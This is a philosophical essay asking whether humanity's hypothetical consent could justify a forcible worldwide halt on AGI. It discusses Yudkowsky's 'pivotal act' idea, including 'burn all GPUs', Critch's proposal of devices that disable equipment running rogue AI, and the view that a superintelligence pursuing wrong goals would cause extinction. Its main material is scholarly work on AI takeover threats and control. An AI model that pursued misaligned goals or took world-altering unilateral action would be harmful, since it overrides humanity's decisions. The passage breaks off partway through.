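# Whether humanity's hypothetical agreement to a halt on AGI can be specified

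## A decisive halt on AGI and the appeal to what humanity would agree to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. The leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can, and some researchers expect a catastrophe if they succeed. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, the expected outcome is human extinction. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to prevent this. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who said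 he would tell governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. Hinton has also said that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%.

A decisive halt is an action that stops AGI development everywhere, for long enough to matter, whether or not everyone affected has agreed. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a much weaker measure, in which one company stops its own work on more capable systems and resumes if the others do not follow. Unlike a company that stops its own work, an actor that stops everyone else's needs permission or a good reason for acting without it.

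Some people justify a decisive halt on AGI on the grounds that humanity would agree to it if it were informed and thinking clearly. This raises the questions of whether an agreement that nobody made can justify anything, and whether there is a definite answer to what people would agree to when they disagree so deeply about how dangerous AI is.

### One actor or many

The idea that a single actor might have to end the danger comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. He calls this a pivotal act, and a decisive halt is one example. His definition, in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, is wider and covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He sets the bar high so that people cannot pass off merely useful work as decisive. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis do not qualify. He compares AI research to dealing through a deck of cards in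 which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important. A joker that keeps any ace from ever turning up, as a permanent halt would, matters enormously, though Yudkowsky adds that it would not necessarily be good. His list of possible pivotal acts includes preventing all hostile superintelligences, and he says that in the nice case this would be only temporary and would do only acceptable collateral damage.

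Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that somebody must do something on this scale. The chips that AI runs on (GPUs) are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he estimates that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five more will be able to. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay this, because weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI. Building a system too weak to be dangerous doesn't help either, because it couldn't stop anybody else. So while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it to carry out one very large act that prevents others from building an unsafe one. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which he does not advocate but offers as a slight overestimate of how much power the task would take.

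This argument is about what would work, not what is permitted. Yudkowsky's public proposals rely on law. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he distinguishes the force of a well-run state, which people can predict and avoid, from other kinds of violence. It would be a mistake to read him as telling a laboratory to seize the world's computers.

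Nate Soares, also of MIRI, has defended the small group more directly. He concedes that a competent worldwide collaboration would ideally steer the transition to AGI, and that it would be wrong for a few people to decide directly how the future goes. But he argues that no such collaboration exists, that committees work badly, and that the world ends if nobody acts, so the task falls to whoever is in a position to do it. Soares distinguishes this from a seizure of power by what the group does afterwards. It ends the immediate danger, settles as little else as it can, and passes the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth. To show why that room matters, he asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had been able to lock in their morals for good. He also guesses that what he would want after ideal reflection would differ little or not at all from what humanity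 as a whole would want after the same reflection, which comes close to saying that humanity would agree with him. One reader objected that human values would not all converge on a single point.

A halt probably also settles more than that. People who hoped AGI would find a cure for them in time lose those years, and no later process can give them back.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a project planning to shut down all its rivals by force would cause trouble well before it acted. It would have to hire people who could tolerate hacking competitors, wrecking their hardware or threatening them. Other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its own staff would start to suspect one another of wavering. If it ever held a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut the project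 down or defend themselves. Rivals who learned of the plan would be afraid, and would race harder and take more risks.

Critch accepts both premises of the usual argument for such a project. AGI could cause extinction, and if other developers keep working after somebody builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first developer must therefore destroy the others' hardware. He thinks that developer will probably create other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. Critch favours humanity having tools to destroy hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AGI developers to plan to build them.

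His sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), gives an example of the alternative. Suppose the whole internet becomes far more secure and includes a network of devices that can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each put in a part. He thinks such a process is safer, because the change comes piece by piece, and easier, because nobody has to fear that one group is about to change the whole world. He does not predict that humanity will manage it.

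Yudkowsky replied sharply in the comments, asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague plan only sounds less frightening. A commenter on Critch's earlier post objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter thought that people who favour pivotal acts are more pessimistic than Critch about persuading the world's institutions, and are not committing a fallacy.

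Critch seems right that planning a forcible shutdown would make the race worse, and Irving-style restraint by one company avoids that problem only because it forces nobody. But Yudkowsky's question about the countries that refuse matters most for consent. The states and companies that take part in a pivotal process really do agree to it, but it also affects people who never agreed, and a country that held out would face many actors instead of one. In a comment, Critch himself described a trade-off between doing the most good unilaterally and preserving "consent norms".

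### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

Actual consent is agreement that a person has given. People usually give it in words, as when a patient signs a form before an operation, but they can also give it tacitly, through conduct. Someone who orders soup in a restaurant has agreed to pay for it, even if nobody mentions money. Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. If a man is unconscious and bleeding, for example, a surgeon operates at once because the man would agree if he could.

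There is no actual consent to a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. That might change. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity, which is a reason to expect governments to sign once they see the danger. The hard case is the one in which some governments refuse to sign, or sign without meaning it, because someone would then need to impose the halt. That actor might be a state rather than a laboratory. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty warns that states which grasp the threat may take military action against those trying to build superintelligence. Neither a state nor a laboratory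 could easily ask everyone first, since asking would give its targets time to prepare.

Appealing to tacit consent does not seem to work any better. A diner who orders soup tacitly agrees to pay for it, because he could have left without ordering. Nobody can opt out of a halt on AGI or of its development, so people do not agree to either just by carrying on with their lives.

So a defender of a halt who wants to appeal to consent has to appeal to hypothetical consent, and usually to a strong version of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* calls contemporary contract theory "doubly hypothetical". Contract theorists could ask only how people would answer a survey as they are now, but most ask how people would answer if they were also, for example, better informed or more impartial. Imagining people with such improvements is called idealization.

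A surgeon treating a patient who cannot speak can appeal to what the patient would agree to without questioning the patient's judgment. People who oppose a halt on AGI can speak, and they say no. A defender of the halt therefore has to claim that they would say yes if they knew more or thought better, and then has to answer the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection that an agreement made by an improved version of a person does not obviously bind that person.

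### What "humanity would agree" leaves open

Even if that objection has an answer, "humanity would agree" still has no definite meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman argued that every contract theory must specify who chooses, in what situation, and from which alternatives, and that a theorist free to set these can get almost any result. If people are offered the theorist's preferred option alongside several appalling ones, they will pick it, but their choice doesn't show whether that option is legitimate.

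For a halt on AGI, it helps to count five things, because Ackerman's "alternatives" are worth separating into the proposal and what happens without it, and a group needs a rule for combining its members' answers into one.

1. The parties. These might be all adults now alive, or they might include children and people not yet born. Future people have the most at stake if extinction is likely, and they also stand to lose most if a halt becomes permanent.
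2. The conditions in which we imagine them. "Informed" people have presumably heard how large the risk is, but someone has to choose the figure, and Hinton alone has given two. We might also imagine them as impartial, or as not knowing whether they are old and ill or young and well.
3. The proposal. A ten-year moratorium with inspections is a different thing to agree to than the destruction of every GPU. It also matters who carries it out, and whether anyone can reverse it.
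4. The alternative if they do not agree. In Yudkowsky's argument, it is that somebody builds an unsafe AGI within a few years and everyone dies. Critch thinks outsiders might help to regulate the technology. Someone who would accept a forcible halt to avoid the former might well refuse it if the latter were available.
5. The decision rule. Under unanimity a single refusal defeats the halt, and under majority rule just under half of humanity can refuse and lose. Contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject, offers a third rule. Here a refusal counts only if it is reasonable, which means roughly that the principle burdens the person who refuses it more than the alternatives would burden anyone else.

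Whether humanity would agree to a halt depends on how these choices are combined. Suppose that 80% of well-informed adults would prefer a ten-year halt to an unrestrained race. Humanity then agrees if a majority is enough, but not if agreement must be unanimous. If the alternative is a strict licensing system instead of a race, a majority may no longer prefer the halt, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

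Dropping all the restrictions to make the choice neutral would not help. A chooser with no particular traits, faced with every possible alternative, would have no basis for choosing, as Ackerman also saw. John Rawls, the political philosopher whose work revived social contract theory, thought we could avoid both this problem and a rigged choice by using conditions that people in fact accept as fair. Whether people who disagree about AI share enough of those conditions is a separate question.

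### Underspecified, indeterminate or unknowable

The claim that humanity would agree can fail in three different ways, which are easy to run together.

Humanity's hypothetical agreement to a halt on AGI is underspecified if the question put to people is incomplete. "Would you lend your neighbour your car?" has no answer until you know which neighbour, and for how long. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in effect gave an AI example by arguing that nearly everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk is around 1%, and that everyone would join the fight against AI if it is 50% or more. If that is even roughly right, nobody can answer "would people accept a halt?" until the level of risk is specified.

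The claim is indeterminate if the question is fully specified and still has no single answer. For example, three friends might choose dinner by majority vote. Ann ranks Thai first, then pizza, then curry. Ben ranks pizza first, then curry, then Thai. Cem ranks curry first, then Thai, then pizza. Thai beats pizza by two votes to one, pizza beats curry, and curry beats Thai. We know each friend's full ranking, but no dinner beats both of the others. Humanity's preferences among a permanent ban, a ten-year halt and no halt could form the same kind of cycle.

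The claim is unknowable if it has an answer that nobody can find. For example, a man might die without telling anyone what he thought about organ donation. Perhaps he had made up his mind and would have said yes if asked that morning, but nobody can find out now. Similarly, there might be a fact about how eight billion people would vote on a halt after a year of careful discussion, but we have no way to hold that discussion.

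If the claim that humanity would agree to a halt is underspecified, whoever makes it can repair it by stating the terms, though the repaired claim may turn out to be false. If the question of whether humanity would agree has an answer but we cannot find it, an actor might still guess, and we can ask how good the guess would have to be to justify stopping everyone else. If the question has no answer, more evidence about what people want will not produce one, and an actor who says that humanity would agree is making that choice on humanity's behalf.

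## Whether an agreement that nobody made can justify a halt

Suppose that, once all the terms are specified, humanity would agree to a halt on AGI. Nobody has actually agreed, so why should a hypothetical agreement matter? Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, raised the same question about John Rawls's argument that principles of justice are fair if people would choose them without knowing their own talents, tastes and ambitions.

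Dworkin points out that an actual contract is itself a reason to hold people to its terms. If you sign a bad lease because you misjudged the market, your signature is still a strong reason to hold you to the rent. A hypothetical contract adds no such reason because, Dworkin says, it is "no contract at all".

### The poker deck, the painting and the patient

Dworkin imagines a game of poker in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One player suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win the pot. The first player might reply that the other would have agreed to this if they had discussed it before they started. That is probably true, but for Dworkin it is only an indirect way of saying that the solution is so fair and sensible that only someone with money at stake would object. If the other player can show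 that the solution is unfair, the agreement he never made gives him no separate reason to accept it.

A hypothetical agreement to a rule is not always even evidence that the rule is fair. A player might have wanted a game so badly that he would have accepted any rule. He can then admit that he would have agreed and still say he was lucky that nobody proposed the rule.

A company close to building AGI would lose its lead in a halt, roughly as a card player with the winning hand would lose out if the game were called off. Ten years earlier, its founders might well have agreed that everybody should stop if the systems became dangerous. Reminding them of this is a good way to find out whether they object to a halt on principle or because they are ahead. But plenty of people who oppose a halt have no stake in the race. Some are ill and hope for a cure, and others have studied the arguments about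 extinction and disagree with them. Some agreements would also prove nothing even if people had made them. For example, a small country might have signed a treaty against AGI only because a larger one threatened its trade.

In another of Dworkin's examples, he owns a painting and would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he discovers that it is worth far more. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not make it fair for a court to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday. Similarly, it might be sensible before a race to sell your ticket on an outsider for twice what you paid, but nobody may take the ticket from you at that price when the horse is about to win. So even if everyone would accept a halt while they did not know whether they were healthy or dying, that is a poor reason to enforce it on a woman who has since learned that she has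 two years to live.

Defenders of a halt more often claim that people would agree if they knew more, not less. The painting example does not quite address that claim, but it is easy to adapt. Suppose the owner turns down $100 for the painting, and an expert has privately established that it is a fake worth $5. The owner would gladly accept the offer if he knew. The expert still can't take the painting and leave $100 in its place. He can tell the owner what he has found and let him decide.

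Dworkin does make an exception for a man who is unconscious and bleeding. If a doctor has every reason to think the man would consent to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving it, even if the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. Dworkin explains that the man's will was already inclined towards the transfusion, at that time and in those circumstances, so he lost nothing by not being asked.

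### Whether urgency or secrecy makes humanity like the patient

Unlike Dworkin's unconscious patient, humanity is awake. People who already want a halt, and would say so today, still resemble the patient, since they lose little if nobody consults them. A man who says no today and would say yes only after a year of study does not, because he does not want a halt at the time somebody imposes it.

When there is no time to ask people whether they agree to a halt, a guess may be the best anyone can do for those who have never thought about AGI. If a government learns on Monday that a company will finish a dangerous system on Thursday, it cannot consult eight billion people by then, just as a surgeon in an emergency cannot wait for an unconscious patient to wake up. But urgency does not override a refusal. If a patient told her surgeon last week that she did not want the operation, he may not operate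 just because there is no time to ask her again. Few actors could stop AGI development everywhere at three days' notice, and one that spends years acquiring the means to do it has time to ask.

Asking would also warn the actor's targets, but that is a different difficulty from a patient being unconscious and unable to answer. A surgeon who kept a patient asleep for fear that he would refuse could not claim afterwards that it had been impossible to ask him.

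It may be possible to keep the operation secret without keeping the principle secret. Citizens can approve of undercover policing in general without knowing whom the police are watching. Similarly, people could debate whether anyone may ever stop AGI by force, on what evidence and under whose control, while the date and method stay hidden. Waldron (1987), in *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism*, argues that liberals want a society whose workings do not depend on mystification or a "noble lie". He cites Rawls's rule against principles that work well only while few people know about them. That rule would exclude a plan that would collapse if people heard of it, but could allow a publicly debated policy of emergency halts. The need to hide such a plan is also some evidence that people would not agree to it.

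### Whether the reasons for agreeing make the agreement redundant

Jeremy Waldron also explains that asking what people accept concerns their will, while asking what they would accept under certain conditions concerns the reasons they might have for exercising it one way or another. Rousseau wanted the people themselves to express their will regularly. Kant focused on reasons instead, and thought a law was just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would probably refuse if asked. Waldron warns that real people often do not act on the reasons philosophers attribute to them.

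The philosopher David Enoch uses this distinction to pose a dilemma in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). If hypothetical consent is supposed to matter because it involves people's will, the worry is that they have not exercised their will. Consenting is a power, like the power to sell your house, and it has no effect unless you use it. If hypothetical consent is supposed to matter because it reveals people's reasons, the worry is that those reasons already justify the act, so the consent adds nothing.

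Enoch turns the worry about redundancy into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to a halt on AGI, it has five steps:

1. A halt is permissible because people would consent to it.
2. People would consent to it because of certain underlying reasons, such as the danger that AGI will kill them.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So a halt is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
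5. So hypothetical consent does no work in justifying a halt.

Enoch is willing to accept everything up to step 4, but he denies that step 5 follows. He draws an analogy with explaining a biological fact by a chemical one. Suppose a substance has some effect in the body because it dissolves in water. It dissolves because of its physical structure, but several other structures would have made it dissolve too, and the effect would have been the same. So its solubility explains the effect better than the details of its structure do, even though the structure makes it soluble.

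Consent might work the same way. An unconscious patient might want a transfusion because she fears death, because she does whatever doctors tell her, or because she has a philosophy paper to finish. If the doctor may proceed in all these cases, but not when she would have refused, then what matters is whether she would have consented, not why. Enoch adds that her love of life is a reason for her to accept the transfusion, while the doctor's permission may come from the fact that she would accept it.

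People's reasons for accepting a halt could be just as mixed. One man fears extinction, another thinks building minds is impious, and a translator wants to keep her job. If a halt would be permissible whichever of these reasons moved them, their hypothetical consent is not redundant.

But Enoch doesn't claim that his reply works for every hypothetical condition. It suits "if she were conscious" and perhaps "if he were well informed", because these leave open why the person would agree. It suits "if he were rational" less well. If a rational person is one who responds to good reasons, asking what he would agree to is already asking what the good reasons are. (Enoch allows that things may be different if being rational just means pursuing your own ends effectively.) The claim about a halt is that people would agree to one if they were informed and thinking clearly. If "thinking clearly" turns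 out to mean recognising that AGI is too dangerous to build, the appeal to consent adds nothing, and defenders of a halt would do better to argue for that directly.

Hypothetical consent could still be useful as evidence. Enoch compares it to asking what Jesus would do. People who ask this can treat the answer as evidence that an act is right without thinking it is right because Jesus would do it. Similarly, if careful people with very different values would all accept a halt, that is some reason to think a halt is a good idea, whether or not it gives anyone permission to impose one.

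### Permission to impose a halt and the duty to obey it

Another reply to Ronald Dworkin is that he has misunderstood what hypothetical consent is for. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, points out that most moral principles never depended on actual consent. Nobody thinks the duty not to hurt people binds only those who have agreed to it. So when philosophers argue that a moral principle holds because suitably idealized people would choose it, they are not offering hypothetical consent as a substitute for actual consent, and the lack of actual consent is no objection. T. M. Scanlon's theory, which tests principles by whether people could reasonably reject them, is of this kind.

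Cynthia Stark also denies that the agreement is a mere figure of speech. On her reading of Rawls, his principles are just because people would choose them by a fair procedure, rather than being chosen because they are already just. If that is right, removing the choice from the argument also removes the justification.

This is the most promising use of hypothetical consent in the case for a halt. Idealized people might choose the principle that nobody may build a system that could kill everyone until there is good evidence that it is safe. If they would, then on Stark's account developers have a reason to follow it voluntarily. A company could not exempt itself by pointing out that it never agreed.

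But Stark argues that your having a reason to stop doesn't give somebody else a right to stop you. If you agree to pay a man $25 to weed your garden and then fail to pay, he may make you pay. If he weeds it without asking and tells you that you would have agreed, he may not make you pay, even if he is right. As she puts it, "Only actual consent sanctions coercion." This leaves open that states may sometimes coerce people who haven't consented, but the justification must then come from something other than consent.

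She therefore separates legitimacy from obligation. A principle or institution is legitimate if there is a good justification for it, and hypothetical consent can supply one, but this doesn't show that a particular person has to obey. Canada's government may be legitimate, but an American in Ohio has no duty to obey it. To get from legitimacy to obligation, Rawls relied on a separate moral duty to support just institutions that apply to us. Stark thinks a state may force people to follow a legitimate rule only if they have an obligation to follow it. On her terms, hypothetical consent can help show that the principle behind a halt is a good one, but someone who wants to impose the halt must also show, on other grounds, that developers have a duty to obey the actor enforcing it and that this actor may use force.

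Waldron, by contrast, calls an order legitimate if it is permissible to enforce it, and he thinks that hypothetical consent can sometimes help make it permissible. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because she would have agreed, although she has no duty to undergo the operation. But a promise that you would have made does not add a "scintilla" of obligation. Waldron therefore thinks that a state may sometimes force people to do something they have no obligation to do. He takes an example from Hobbes, who thought that a sovereign may execute rebels and that the rebels may still try to escape. On Waldron's view, an actor might be permitted to shut down a data centre even though its owner did nothing wrong by trying to keep it running. On Stark's view, the actor may not force the owner to comply if he has no duty to do so.

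Waldron seems right that force can be justified even against someone who isn't breaching a duty. For example, we may restrain a sleepwalker who is about to stab someone, though he is breaching no duty. But we restrain him to protect the other person, and it doesn't matter whether the sleepwalker would have consented.

Waldron also claims little for hypothetical consent. He thinks it would be wrong to use an unconscious man as a punching bag even if the man would happily have agreed to spar, though less wrong than if he would never have agreed. If Waldron is right, a forcible halt that people would accept once they were informed is less wrong than one they would reject even then, but it may still be wrong.

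In *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, Fox (2014) disagrees with the near-consensus that hypothetical consent cannot bind anyone. Fox argues that showing a person she would have consented to something shows her what follows from principles that are already part of who she takes herself to be. If she ignores this, she undermines her own self-understanding. An AI researcher who thinks of herself as someone who would never gamble with strangers' lives might stop for this reason. But she imposes that consequence on herself, and it does not obviously follow that anybody else may force her to stop.

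### Refusals that do not count

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, David Estlund (2005) starts from the fact that consent sometimes doesn't count, for example when someone gives it at gunpoint. He asks why we should assume that a refusal always counts, however bad it is.

Suppose that a plane has crashed, and a flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger called Joe that she needs him to do as she says. Joe wrongly refuses. If nobody can have authority over us without our consent, his wrongful refusal frees him from any duty to follow her instructions. Estlund concludes instead that the refusal is null, and that Joe is under her authority just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

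Authority here means the moral power to require people to do things by telling them to. People can be bound by an order even when it is slightly mistaken. If the flight attendant tells Joe to fetch bandages, and he correctly thinks it would be wiser to look for water first, he should still fetch the bandages. Estlund also thinks that if a person would have been bound whether she accepted or refused the authority, she is bound even if nobody asked her.

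This theory is attractive to someone who wants to impose a halt. If AGI is about to kill everyone, and a competent actor orders all the laboratories to stop training, they would surely be wrong to refuse. They would have a duty to stop whether or not they had agreed, even if the order went a little further than necessary.

Normative consent would not give the actor everything it needs. Estlund accepts that some wrongful refusals still count. If a friend has often lent you his car, you may owe him the loan of yours, but if you refuse, he is not permitted to take it to go to the cinema. A refusal of sex always counts, even if it breaks a promise. But a roommate who never lets you play your stereo eventually loses her veto. Estlund has no general rule to separate these cases. He notes that when a refusal of authority is null, the only result is a duty to obey, not permission to interfere with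 the refuser's person or property. So normative consent might make it wrong for a laboratory to keep training after the order, but it would not make it permissible to burn the laboratory's GPUs. Waldron's surgeon is in the reverse position, with permission to act on a patient who has no duty to submit.

The flight attendant has training and a recognised position, and everybody can see the wreckage. With AGI, several governments and companies might claim to be in charge, and many people do not believe there is an emergency. A laboratory with good grounds for thinking the danger is slight would not obviously be wrong to refuse. This also makes it harder to accept that asking makes no difference. When people disagree about whether refusing would be wrong, asking gives those who would refuse a chance to explain why it isn't.

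The main objection to Estlund's theory resembles Dworkin's objection to Rawls. It is wrong for Joe to refuse because people are hurt and the flight attendant knows what to do, and these facts might give her authority directly, without any appeal to consent. Estlund answers that Joe faces a different question, which is whether it would be wrong to refuse her authority if she did not already have any. In his example, a driver asks a passenger to do as he says about looking after the car. Refusing might be wrong just because it is very rude, and that rudeness does not in itself create authority. Estlund therefore holds that the facts create a duty to consent, that this duty creates the authority, and that the duty cannot be left out of the explanation.

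Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument because it depends on what people would agree to if they did what they morally should. Edmundson (2011) argues more broadly that theories of this sort, including Estlund's, do not share enough of the virtues of real consent to establish a duty to obey the state. This dispute makes little practical difference to a halt, because with or without hypothetical consent as a middle step, the laboratories have a duty to stop only if the danger is serious enough and the actor giving the orders is fit to give them.

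### Alienation and sovereignty

Enoch does think that hypothetical consent can sometimes do what actual consent does. To find out when, he asks why actual consent matters and considers five patients who need a transfusion. Two are conscious and refuse. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions, and the other is terrified of needles. Two more are the same except that they are unconscious and would refuse if awake. The fifth is unconscious and would gladly accept.

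Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the unconscious patient who would accept and the unconscious patient who is afraid of needles. He is unsure about the other three, but he is certain that treating either of the Christian Scientists is morally worse than treating the corresponding patient who is afraid of needles.

It isn't easy to say why. Both unconscious patients would refuse if they were awake, so their hypothetical answers don't distinguish them. There still seems to be a difference even if we suppose that neither would refuse if fully rational and that both would be happy about the transfusion afterwards. Enoch's explanation is that the Christian Scientist identifies with her refusal. She doesn't want the transfusion, and she wants to be a person who doesn't want it. The anxious patient would probably like to be rid of his fear, or at least not to act on it. Overriding his fear frustrates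 a desire, while overriding the Christian Scientist's faith attacks something close to the centre of who she is.

Enoch distinguishes a concern about alienation, which is about being treated against your deep commitments, from a concern about sovereignty, which is about having the last say. His daughter sometimes worries about his health and won't pass him the salt. His deep commitments have nothing to do with salt, but if he insists and she still keeps it from him, she wrongs him, because it is his dinner and his decision. The table shows which concern the transfusion raises for each patient.

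| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | Alienation | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious Patient | Would accept | No | No |
| Unconscious Anxious Patient | Would refuse out of fear | No | No |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse out of faith | Yes | No |
| Conscious Anxious Patient | Refuses out of fear | No | Yes |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses out of faith | Yes | Yes |

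Hypothetical consent can address the concern about alienation, but not the concern about sovereignty. If a person would accept some treatment under conditions that bring out her deep commitments and filter out desires she disowns, the treatment is not an attack on who she is. But if the decision is hers and she has made it, it does not matter that she would have decided differently under other conditions.

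Some people who resist a halt on AGI are probably like the anxious patient. An engineer who works on AGI because his rivals do might be relieved if somebody ended the race. A halt would frustrate his ambition without alienating him from anything he cares about deeply. But a scientist who has devoted her life to building AGI because she believes it will end disease is more like the Christian Scientist, because a halt would go against one of her deepest commitments. This would be true even if she would change her mind after thinking more clearly, since Enoch supposes the same about the Christian Scientist and still thinks the Christian Scientist's refusal matters. Someone with a deep religious objection to building minds, however, would be alienated if AGI arrived. So the concern about alienation counts against a halt for some people and in favour of one for others.

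Sovereignty is a bigger obstacle. Enoch argues that in politics we care a lot about who gets to decide. He thinks it would be "entirely ludicrous" to force a policy on an opponent and then tell him that his freedom is intact because he would accept the policy under suitable hypothetical conditions. A dictatorship that ruled in line with everybody's deep commitments would have that in its favour, but it would still be a dictatorship. Enoch concludes that theories that base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless". A ten-year halt would need inspectors, rules and penalties, so it would be a form of government. A single strike on the world's data centres would not govern anyone afterwards, but it would make a decision for everybody that they might reasonably expect a say in.

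A supporter of a halt can fairly reply that the developers have not asked for anyone's agreement either. If AGI might kill everybody, then a company that builds it decides for everybody, including people who do not want strangers to gamble with their lives. It also isn't clear that stopping the company violates its sovereignty. Enoch has the last say about the salt on his own plate. But if he were about to pour something into the family's soup, and his daughter had good evidence that it was poison, she could knock it out of his hand without considering whether he would agree if he knew.

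This reply is strong, but it no longer relies on consent. The daughter may act because the powder endangers other people. If the rest of the family have looked at the packet, think it is salt and want it in their soup, she is overruling them too. She might still be right to do so if it is poison, but she could not claim to be acting with their agreement.

### People who refuse

Enoch gives one example in which it may be permissible to act against an open refusal. A man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. You know, but you share no language with him, and an interpreter will take time to arrive. You hold him back, although he protests. It seems natural to say that you may do this because he would agree if he knew the bridge was unsafe.

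Many supporters of a halt see AGI in this way. They think people want to go ahead because they do not realise what will happen to them, and would thank anyone who stopped them. The comparison with the man at the bridge is reasonable for someone who has never heard the case for danger and wants above all to stay alive. But you may hold the man only until the interpreter comes and tells him the bridge is unsafe. If he thinks it over and still wants to cross alone, his earlier ignorance is no longer a reason to hold him.

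The bridge case supports at most a short halt, lasting until people have heard the evidence and had a real chance to decide. It does not support imposing a ten-year halt on people who have already heard the warnings and rejected them. Many opponents of a halt have read about the risk of extinction, and some work on AI themselves, but they think the bridge will hold. An actor who stops them may have a good reason, because other people will fall if the bridge gives way, but the actor would still be overriding an informed decision.

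## Whether anyone could reasonably reject a halt, or the lack of one

An actor that imposes a halt on people who have heard the warnings and disagree cannot claim their consent, but it might be able to justify the halt to them. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is a theory of what it takes to justify an act to other people.

### Which complaints count

Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject, assuming everyone is informed, under no pressure and looking for principles they could all accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that a reasonable person withdraws her complaint against a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else more.

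Scanlon restricts these complaints in two ways. First, people may object only on their own behalf. You can object that a principle would kill you, take away your control over your own life or treat you as if you did not matter, but not that it would make the world worse. This excludes some common arguments for a halt. The online essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* warns that anyone who bets on AGI is risking the biosphere and human heritage, which many people value even above their own survival. Scanlon does not claim that his theory covers all of morality, so he can agree that losing these would be terrible, but no one can make that complaint on her own behalf. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later can't object either, because they will never exist.

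The other restriction is that we compare complaints one by one and never add them up. In Scanlon's example, a technician called Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to help him is to interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. We should help Jones, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that this restriction is meant to protect individuals from being sacrificed to the general good.

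This applies to both supporters and opponents of a halt on AGI. Each has to argue from what would happen to one person, so a supporter cannot appeal to eight billion deaths as a total, and an opponent cannot appeal to the number of patients AI might cure.

### Whether Scanlon escapes the objection to hypothetical contracts

Scanlon's test depends on whether people could reasonably reject a principle, not on whether they do. Torturing a man is wrong even if he does not object, and a developer cannot defeat a good principle by refusing to accept it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says he somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement, when he thinks it rests on the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. So Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract binds no one does not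 apply to Scanlon's view. Cynthia Stark similarly argued that the objection does not apply to moral principles in general.

But a defender of a halt who relies on Scanlon can no longer say that humanity would agree to it. She has to argue that nobody has a good enough reason to refuse, which is a moral judgment.

Critics add that the test is redundant. If we already know that a halt is wrong, anyone can reject it for that reason, and if we don't know, we cannot use the test to find out. Contractualists answer that people may complain only about what a principle would do to them or how it would treat them, not that it is wrong, and that we find out what is wrong by comparing those complaints. This seems a fair answer, but somebody still has to judge which complaint is stronger. Scanlon accepts that facts about reasons may not be fully determinate, and that some questions of right and wrong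 may therefore have no definite answer.

The test also takes account of people's interest in having a say. Suppose a city has to remove dangerous waste. If it warns everybody, some people will come to look and breathe the fumes. If it works in secret, fewer people will be hurt, but they will have had no chance to stay away. Contractualists think the city should warn people, because everyone has reason to object to officials hiding important information from them on the grounds that they cannot be trusted with it. Somebody who plans to stop AGI in secret because the public would not understand has to answer the same objection, even if the plan would save lives.

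### Three principles and who would object to them

There are at least three principles that people might adopt about AGI.

- Free Development: developers may expose everyone to the risk from AGI.
- Unilateral Halt: whoever is able to stop AGI development may do so without anyone's authorisation.
- Authorised Halt: people may stop AGI development only through an authorised process, such as a treaty.

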